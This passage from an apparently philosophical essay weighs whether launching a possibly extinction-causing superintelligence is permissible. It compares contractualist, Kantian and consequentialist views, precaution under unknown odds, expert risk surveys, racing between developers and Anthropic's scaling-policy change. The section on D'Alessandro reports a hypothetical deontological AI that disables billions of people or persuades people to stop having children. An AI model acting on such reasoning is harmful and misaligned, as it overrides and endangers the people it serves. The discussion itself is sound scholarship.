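Curran's philanthropist fails to remove a danger, while the developer creates one. For very small risks, this difference matters less than one might expect, because Curran's measure of a complaint is the same whichever way an act changes someone's prospects. In a footnote on choosing a flight path, she discounts the complaint of an islander who might die in a crash, just as she discounts those of people the philanthropist does not help.

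A launch might be certain to save ten dying patients but have a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. In expectation, it would kill 4,000 living people and, if the future would otherwise have held 10^16 people, prevent another 5 billion lives. Rethink Priorities accepts that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. But even if imposing a risk counts 25 times as heavily as withholding a benefit, each living person's complaint against the launch is only one 80,000th as strong as a patient's complaint against cancelling it. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must therefore allow the launch.

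Curran's result does not apply to living people when the risk is 2 per cent. Nobody has to accept a one-in-50 chance of death to give a stranger 20 more years of life, so complaints about a risk of that size pass the test that Harry's complaint fails. A contractualist who allows limited adding up can therefore combine these complaints. In version two, 7.2 billion people each lose 0.8 expected years, and she would forbid the launch if she counted danger three times as heavily as a missed benefit. If she compared complaints one at a time, she would have to count danger more than 23 times as heavily to forbid it.

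The developer also has far more control over the risk than the philanthropist. People in the distant future have weak claims on the philanthropist because he can do so little for them, but the developer can remove the whole 2 per cent risk by not launching. Rethink Priorities likewise concedes that contractualists should put preventing extinction ahead of fighting malaria if the risk to living people is high enough and someone can reduce it enough.

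But the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it does not help people who will never exist if the launch fails, because if they have no complaint, giving extra weight to danger does not create one.

### Whether avoiding harm could favour extinction

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that some non-consequentialists may have reason to welcome extinction. He asks whether an advanced AI designed with a deontological morality would be safe, and finds several popular versions of deontology dangerous.

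One of his arguments starts from the principle that only a much larger benefit can justify a harm. Having a child brings about all the pains of a life as well as all its pleasures. If a harm counts ten times as heavily as a benefit, it is wrong to create a person whose life will be nine parts good to one part bad. Having children is then nearly always wrong, and if everyone followed the principle, humanity would die out. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but the first argument doesn't need that claim. Another argument starts from the premise that nobody can consent to being born.

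D'Alessandro also considers philosophers who refuse to add up deaths. Some of them would choose between saving a few people and saving many by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. If the choice were between extinction and the loss of half the population, such a lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

An obvious reply is that deontological duties tell each agent not to do wrong, rather than to stop others from doing it, so an AI that thought it wrong to have children would have no licence to kill prospective parents. D'Alessandro answers that such duties may cover an agent's own future acts. If the AI expected people to use it to bring 10^23 others into existence, it might think it right to disable 10 billion people first. It might also simply persuade people to stop having children. He grants that most humans would take such a conclusion as strong evidence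 against the theory, but doubts we could rely on an AI to do the same.

The argument from harm is weaker than it looks, because it gives harm extra weight even when the same person bears the harm and receives the benefit. Plausibly, one person may not harm another just to give a third a slightly larger benefit. But a surgeon who causes a patient pain to cure him need not show that the cure is worth ten times the pain. D'Alessandro considers counting harm only twice as heavily as benefit, but worries that this would bring deontology close to consequentialism. A deontologist could instead keep the full weight and apply it only when the harm and the benefit fall on different people.

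That would not answer Benatar's further argument, that new people will harm others. Unruh replies to the similar paralysis argument that there is no special reason against causing harm when an act increases nobody's risk of suffering it. D'Alessandro accepts this reply, and it seems to work here too, at least if having a child makes no particular person's prospects worse.

None of these arguments would excuse a developer who killed 8 billion people without their consent. But they imply that a successful launch could also be objectionable if it enabled humanity to fill the galaxy with new people.

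### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. For a consequentialist who takes the impersonal view and expects a long future, nearly all the loss lies in the lives that never happen. If the future would have held 10^16 people, the 8 billion deaths are less than a millionth of the loss. Contractualists can also think the loss terrible, because Scanlon offers his theory as an account of what we owe to one another, not of everything that matters. But they cannot easily say that the lost future makes the launch a greater wrong to anyone.

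Kantians could argue either way about whether there should be future people. In a paper described by Queen's University, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. He notes that adding up happiness cannot explain why losing a utopia would be so much worse than losing a dystopia, since a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness. A Kantian could say that something of unique value ends with the last rational being. But the persons Kant tells us to treat as ends are existing ones, and D'Alessandro cites a study that finds considerable support in Kant for having no children.

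Suppose the developer must choose between two designs. The first has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. The second has a 3 per cent chance of killing 99 per cent of people, but would leave 80 million survivors who could rebuild. The expected death toll among people now alive is 160 million with the first and about 238 million with the second. A consequentialist who takes the person-affecting view would choose the first, as would an ex ante contractualist and a Kantian who wants the smallest chance of killing anyone. A consequentialist who counts 10^16 future people would choose the second, because the first carries an expected loss of 200 trillion future lives. A Kantian who cared enough about the survival of rational life would also choose the second, despite its higher expected death toll among the living.

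## Deciding when no one knows the odds

In the original launch case, the developer knows p, the probability that her system kills everyone, but real developers do not. A cut-off of 33 or 4.8 per cent is little help to a developer who can't tell whether p is above or below it, so she also needs a way to choose when the odds are doubtful or unknown.

### Known odds, degrees of belief and ignorance

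Anyone can work out the odds on a roulette wheel by counting its pockets, and check them by spinning it repeatedly. Nobody can rerun an election, but a voter can still have a degree of belief that her candidate will win, which shows in the bets she would accept. Polls and past results make some degrees of belief fairly reliable. Others rest on so little evidence that two careful people who share it can give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. The physicists of 1945 had no past cases from which to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and AI developers have none from which to estimate the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone.

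*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes how decision theorists list the options and the possible states of the world, then give each option a value in each state. They discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Choosing among the rest is harder because the best option usually depends on the state. In version one, launching is better if the system works and worse if it fails, so the developer can discard neither option.

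*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. The table applies them to version one, assuming everyone has exactly 40 years left.

| Rule | Advice | If success gives 60 years | If success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Make the worst outcome as good as possible | Don't launch | Don't launch |
| Minimax regret | Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | Don't launch | Launch |
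| Indifference | Treat all possibilities as equally likely | Don't launch | Launch |
| Hurwicz | Weigh the best outcome against the worst | Launch if the best outcome gets over two thirds of the weight | Launch if it gets over 3% |

Regret is the gap between what an option gives and what the best option would have given. The regret is 40 years for launching a system that fails and 20 years (1,360 on the more generous assumption) for holding back one that would have worked. The result of the indifference rule depends on how the developer lists the possibilities. If she lists three ways of succeeding and one way of failing, the rule gives failure only one chance in four, and launching for a possible 60 years has an expected value of 45 years, compared with 40 for holding back.

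### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about which rule people should use when they must agree on the basic institutions of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls called this thought experiment the original position. Scanlon's test allows people to object on behalf of someone in a particular situation, but in the original position, ignorance is supposed to make even selfish people choose fairly.

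Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks which society a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it, from the best-off to the worst-off. Her expected welfare in each society would equal its average welfare, so she would choose the society with the highest average. Harsanyi thus derives a form of utilitarianism from a social contract.

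In version one, his rule gives the consequentialist cut-off of one third. The equal chances apply only to who a person will be, so he still needs a value for p and would use the best available degree of belief. If the developer had no evidence and assigned success and failure a probability of one half each, he too would reject a launch for 60 years but accept one for 1,400.

Rawls refuses to use probabilities that no evidence supports. He thinks people in the original position would follow maximin, and so would judge institutions by how the worst-off person fares. If everyone has exactly 40 years left, not launching guarantees them those 40 years, while launching might leave them none. Maximin therefore rules out the launch, however long people would live if it succeeded.

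A real population complicates this result, because somebody will die today whatever the developer does. The worst position is then about equally bad with or without a launch. Rawls's tie-breaking rule is to compare the second-worst position, then the third, and so on, which still counts against a launch that might kill everyone. But suppose people knew that p was 2 per cent and used maximin only for the question of who they would be. Someone with a month to live could expect 58.8 years from a launch, so they would approve it. They would even approve it at a 99 per cent risk. Maximin forbids the launch only when people also ignore how likely failure is, and concern for the worst-off is not enough. (Rawls designed his argument for institutions rather than single acts, so he need not accept either verdict.)

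### Whether maximin is rational

Harsanyi objects that nobody could live by maximin, because it would forbid even crossing a street. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, which means catching a plane. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the job.

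He also argues that refusing to use probabilities is impossible. He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet she takes, she acts as if that outcome has at least an even chance. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. In version one, a developer who holds back acts as if p were at least one third. If success would give everyone 1,400 years, a developer who holds back acts as if p were at least 97 per cent.

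The election argument is less conclusive than it looks. Many people would rather bet $100 on a fair coin than take either of Harsanyi's bets. No single probability for the candidate's winning explains that preference, because one of the two bets must have at least an even chance of paying out. Harsanyi would call these people irrational, but they may dislike relying on odds they have no reason to trust. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. The Chicago example counts against extreme risk avoidance, but it has little bearing on unknown odds, since airlines have good accident records.

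Moehler argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about morality than about decision theory. Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls wants to represent people as autonomous and owing one another reciprocity. This seems right, so a better theory of rational choice would not settle the dispute. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) adds that each man assumes everyone would agree with his rule, and that critics have asked how anyone could know this.

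### A limited precautionary principle

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only, he thinks, where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Rawls himself recommends it only under three conditions:

- People don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum they can secure.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

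In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) uses these conditions to defend the precautionary principle, which in one well-known version calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. He argues, against critics who call the principle empty, extreme or irrational, that it is reasonable where all three conditions hold, and that climate change is plausibly such a case. Some of the possible effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of an abrupt change. Stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who says this would mean Americans doubling their income by 2062 instead of 2060.

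Superintelligence probably meets the condition about doubtful odds. Dominitz and Manski warn against "incredible certitude", or drawing firm conclusions from assumptions that lack credibility. Giving a precise value for p would be a clear example. But a developer need not know p exactly. If she could be confident that it was between 1 and 20 per cent, an expected-value calculation would favour version one throughout that range. Her ignorance would matter in version two, because the cut-off of 4.8 per cent lies inside the range.

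The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If superintelligence only made people rich, those who already live comfortably might care little about it, as in Jones's model of growth. Longer life would matter more, especially to someone who is dying. The condition is easier to meet when the alternative is to launch later rather than never. About 62 million people, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, die each year. They could lose everything if the launch were delayed by a year, but most other people would lose little.

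Extinction is plainly unacceptable. It is less clear that refusing to launch secures an acceptable minimum, since, as Bostrom points out, everyone now alive will die anyway. The answer depends on whether most people would find a normal lifespan acceptable.

A normal lifespan is probably an acceptable minimum for most people, because nearly everyone already plans around one, and dying after 40 more years is very different from dying next week along with everyone else. But a patient with a month to live has no acceptable minimum to protect, and refusing to launch doesn't guarantee that humanity survives other dangers. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short delay for safety research much better than a permanent ban.

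### Whether precaution forbids everything

The standard objection to precaution is that it forbids both acting and not acting. If we must avoid anything that could cause a catastrophe, we are forbidden both to use the device against the asteroid and to leave it unused, since either choice could kill everyone.

Gardiner restricts the principle to cases where some option secures an acceptable minimum. No option in the asteroid case does, so people can compare the device's 2 per cent risk with the asteroid's 50. This removes the contradiction, but it also means the principle won't apply in many disputes. A developer could escape it by arguing that her system might prevent a deadly pandemic. Hopster notes that scholars of precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. That rules out invented dangers on either side, though deciding what is realistic takes at least a rough sense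 of the odds.

Other critics doubt that one rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* objects that a standard version does not specify who must bear the burden of precaution. If the world delays superintelligence, the people who die in the meantime bear much of that burden.

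*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes a more formal case for caution when choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". One of its rules gives some weight to outcomes nobody has listed, and favours the safe option if its weighted advantage in those outcomes exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage in the listed ones. With a known risk of 2 per cent, version one offers a gain of 18.8 years. If an unlisted outcome would mean losing 40 years, the rule would stop the launch only if that outcome had nearly half as much weight as all the listed ones together. The argument also assumes that most surprises are bad.

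### What experts estimate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that alarm among leading AI experts is already enough to trigger the precautionary principle in international law, which covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The most detailed recent evidence of what experts expect comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

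Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

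| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, five still had a chance above 10 per cent, and all had at least a 5 per cent chance. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy, so an expert could expect a catastrophe without expecting anything close to extinction.

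The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Some thought it implausible that AI with current designs would pursue its own goals, while others doubted that safeguards would reduce that risk much. The published 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, indicates only how precisely the panel's average was measured, not how far individuals differed or how uncertain the danger is. People who volunteer for such a study may also be unusually worried.

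Forecasts of larger disasters are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June of that year how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half the variation in forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

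Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Among 1,321 researchers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The audience's mean, on a slightly different question, was 50.5 per cent before the event. Individual researchers' estimates vary just as widely. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites a researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and one at OpenAI who reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

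### What an average can support

None of these figures is an estimate of p, because a developer needs the risk from launching one system on one date, and the figures cover many systems over several years. They often include misuse by people as well as failures of the technology. She also cannot combine the Delphi results into a single probability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But the risks are probably linked, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability.

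An average of expert estimates can hide a disagreement that a developer could resolve before launching. Suppose that two equally trustworthy experts put p at 1 and 31 per cent. A consequentialist who must decide now should use the average, 16 per cent, which rules out version two. But if a test could show which expert was right, she could launch if the risk was 1 per cent and hold back if it was 31. Judged before the test, this plan would give people about nine months more life on average than never launching. The test would be no use if everyone already knew that the risk was 16 per cent. People who are averse to ambiguity have a further reason to wait, because they give the 31 per cent estimate more weight than the average does.

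Averages are more useful for decisions that don't depend on an exact figure. Jones argues for spending more on AI safety by comparing the risk with that of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the American economy shrank by about 4 per cent as people avoided a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Halving his assumed risk of extinction from 1 to 0.5 per cent lowers the best level of spending from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of GDP, which is still very large. The surveys are good enough evidence to show that the danger is a realistic possibility and to support large-scale precautions, but they cannot show that a particular launch is safe enough. A developer who picks her own figure from such a wide range may well pick one that lets her go ahead.

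## Acting alone, and the argument that someone else will do it anyway

When several developers each settle on their own figure for p, the one with the lowest figure will probably launch first. The original launch case avoids this problem because nobody else can launch. Real developers have rivals, whose actions can count for or against a launch.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a launch would do more harm than good, and any of five developers could carry it out. All five want only what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the launch worthwhile. The probability that at least one makes this mistake and launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it is about 65 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's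 curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The curse can occur even when no one is selfish or biased. If the developers' judgements are about right on average, the most hopeful developer still decides whether the launch happens. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants overran large areas of farmland.

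An act consequentialist may have reason not to follow her own judgement when other developers could also launch. Suppose that half of all possible launches would do good, half would do equal harm, and each developer independently judges correctly nine times out of ten. A developer with no rivals should launch if she judges the launch good, because she is probably right. But if she is one of five, her choice makes a difference only when the other four hold back. If they hold back because they judged the launch harmful, their four judgements outweigh hers. The probability that she alone approves is 0.9 × 0.1^4 for a good launch and 0.1 × 0.9^4 for a harmful one, which is 729 times as high, so her approval is almost certainly mistaken in the only situation where it matters.

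She can reason this way without speaking to the others if she knows roughly how many there are. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, agents should act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds a threshold. That threshold is about half the typical error in an estimate when there are two agents, and equal to it when there are four.

### Letting the group decide

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can pool their evidence and try to agree, or correct their own estimates as described above. If neither is practical, they can keep their opinions but leave the decision to the group. The table compares some ways of leaving it to the group, assuming that each of the five developers also has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a good launch.

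| Who decides | Chance that a harmful launch goes ahead | Chance that a good launch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may launch | 41% | 0.001% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring everyone to agree produces the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. A majority vote does much better, but a vote among those who can build a technology leaves out many of the sceptics, since people who thought it too dangerous may never have learned to build it. A vote among AI companies would have this fault and would also exclude nearly everyone at risk.

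Deferring to a group can also prevent good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the colleagues who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that where people are already too obedient, the unilateralist's curse may do some good by making them bolder. The objection is weaker against restraint in launching dangerous technology, because a group can usually reverse a mistaken refusal to launch, but not a launch that causes extinction.

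The curse is weaker when everyone relies on the same evidence. If all five developers trust the same faulty test, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of a harmful launch stays at 10 per cent however many developers there are. Voting would not reduce that chance. AI companies read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably partly overlap. Developers may also disagree about morals rather than facts, in which case the first to launch could be the one whose moral theory has the highest cut-off for p.

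### The replacement argument

The curse is a reason for restraint if a launch is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. Some developers argue that it matters a great deal who does. If a careful developer stops, they say, a less careful one will take its place, so the careful one should carry on. This replacement argument has three premises:

1. Rivals would launch about as soon if the careful developer stopped.
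2. The careful developer is safer than they are.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race.

Suppose the careful developer's system has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and her rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If she stops and the rival is certain to launch, the risk rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Even if the rival has only a one-in-four chance of launching, stopping leaves a risk of 2.5 per cent. People who would condemn her launch if no one else would launch might therefore accept it to avoid a greater risk.

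This calculation assumes that her launch prevents the rival's. If they both launch and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent risk of the rival launching alone. She therefore needs a reason to think her system would stop later ones or make them safer.

Speeding up the race could also cancel the benefit of her greater care. Suppose research halves the risk from the rival's system every year. If the rival would have launched three years later without her competition, its risk would have fallen to 1.25 per cent, lower than hers. On these numbers, she makes extinction more likely if she brings the rival's launch forward by more than about two years and four months.

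### How well the premises hold up

The history of the atomic bomb gives reason for caution about the first premise, because it shows that someone can be right about having rivals and still overestimate the danger they pose. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody at first, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

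AI developers have rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in the United States, China and Europe, and few people would expect all the others to stop if one did. It is harder to tell whether the others would launch as soon as that company would have. If it had been well ahead, or had been producing ideas that the others copied, its absence might delay the technology.

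The index offers some support for the second premise. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own controls. The grades also describe companies' policies and practices, not their chances of causing a catastrophe. And if Anthropic stopped, its replacement could be a close competitor such as OpenAI, which scored best on risk assessment, rather than one of the three failing companies. Anthropic's presence would then improve safety much less.

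The third premise looks the weakest of the three. A careful company might set an example that improves the others. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top" and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own. But a strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). According to the index, several companies, including Anthropic, also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Some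 of that money might otherwise have gone to its rivals, but such a large sum probably speeds up the race overall.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

An act consequentialist should accept the replacement argument if all three premises are true and her launch would prevent a worse one. But she should be suspicious of her own confidence in it, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If five developers each think they are the safest, at least four are wrong. The curse therefore applies to judgements about one's own safety as well as about the technology. A rule consequentialist can also object that a rule permitting developers to launch whenever they expect a worse rival to do so would allow all five to race, with each using the other four as its justification.

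Many Kantians doubt that the wrong someone else is expected to do can justify doing wrong oneself. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would otherwise have found someone crueller. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a less extreme example. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. (Williams was no Kantian, but many Kantians would agree with him here.)

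The hired killer is an imperfect comparison, because his victim dies either way. If the careful developer's launch cut everyone's risk from 10 to 2 per cent, she would resemble someone who uses the device against the asteroid, and by refusing she might be putting her own innocence ahead of other people's safety. But her rivals, unlike an asteroid, can agree to stop. A Kantian would want to know whether she had asked them to, and whether she would stop if they did. If she would launch anyway, the danger from her rivals is not her real reason.

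Contractualists ask what principle could be justified to everyone if all developers were free to rely on it. Suppose the principle let a developer launch if it merely believed that a less careful rival would otherwise do so. Anyone could reasonably reject this, because it would let whichever developer most overrated its own safety put their life at risk. Another principle would permit a launch only if outsiders had confirmed that it lowered everyone's risk and the developer had publicly offered to stop when its rivals stopped. This is much harder to reject. If the careful developer's launch reduced each person's chance of death from 10 to 2 per cent, nobody would benefit from that developer alone holding back. People would still have a complaint against the developers as a group, because they could have prevented both risks by stopping together.

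### Racing and waiting

Suppose two developers care only about preventing extinction. Each can launch now or wait a year for research that would reduce the risk from either system to 5 per cent. Each thinks that its own system carries an 8 per cent risk today and the other's 12 per cent. Only the first system launched affects the risk, and if both developers launch now, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows one developer's estimates of the extinction risk.

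| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 5% | 12% |
| She races | 8% | 10% |

She should race if she expects the other developer to race, as the replacement argument recommends, but wait if she expects the other to wait. The other developer reasons in the same way, so both could end up racing, at a 10 per cent risk, although each would prefer that both wait, at a 5 per cent risk. On these figures, she should wait if she thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to wait.

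Each developer therefore needs assurance that the other will wait. Both would be protected if each promised to wait as long as the other did, and each could check that the other was keeping the promise. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. If both companies would slow down together, they are in much the same position as the two developers in the table. But if a company wants the profit or power that comes from being first, it may prefer to race even when the others wait. A promise would then not be enough, and a government would have to enforce the agreement.

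Scientists have paused research together before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find this harder, because they compete for investors and operate under several governments.

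A developer who relies on the replacement argument has a duty to seek such an agreement, whichever of the three theories she accepts. For a consequentialist, a 5 per cent risk is better than a 10 per cent risk. A Kantian can hardly cite her rivals' recklessness as a reason for launching if she has made no effort to prevent it. A contractualist would have to explain to everyone at risk why she had not tried the option that was safest for all.

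### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that more dangerous models would need, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change with a version of the replacement argument. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same point in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying that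 it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

The company's announcement adds some practical reasons. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a danger level would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need.

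The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and requires a public risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high overall risk, partly because its rivals are dangerous too, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must approve that report.

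Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up research in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. These resemble the conditional promises that the two developers in the table need. But a single careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both promises, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this is a statement of intention and does not bind the company.

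### What the critics say

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment always had exceptions. The first version made one for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and the company failed to correct them.

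Williams and Freund, who publish with the AI governance institute GovAI, still see a real loss. An actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act, whereas a report in which the company admits to a high risk and then defends going ahead will have much less effect. Other companies may also treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that they never expected Anthropic to keep. They also value the new reports, though these still depend largely on the company's assessment of itself. The unilateralist's curse makes this a serious weakness, because a company that has underestimated its own risk will probably repeat the error in its report.

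A harsher attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan, R. Jay Wallace and Peter Railton, who criticised Nozick's views on compensation.

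The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement also includes no prediction of what would happen if the company stopped, so it doesn't address the first premise of the replacement argument. Its signatories would probably disagree about what would happen. They include founders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, whom *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) links to e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress. But the statement challenges the other two premises. If Anthropic is not safe, it may not be much safer than its replacement, and if it is racing to be first, it is probably making the race faster.

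Williams and Freund argue that even if all the premises are true, and Anthropic cannot stop because its rivals won't, by its own logic it should be pressing hard for rules that would bind them all. They find that it has taken some steps to do so, but fewer than its argument requires.

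## Parfit's argument that the three traditions converge

People with different moral theories could more easily agree on rules that bind every developer if their theories gave them reason to support the same ones. In *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism support the same principles. Their supporters, he wrote, are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If he was right, the traditions disagree about the launch only because people usually state them badly.

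Parfit had a philosophical reason for wanting agreement. *In Search of the Trinity* (Baumann 2021) explains that he thought it irrational to keep a moral belief that equally careful and well-informed people reject, unless one has reason to think they are more likely to be mistaken. He feared that lasting disagreement among experts would undermine the belief that there are moral truths.

### The Triple Theory

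Parfit called his combined view the Triple Theory. On this view an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by a principle that meets three conditions:

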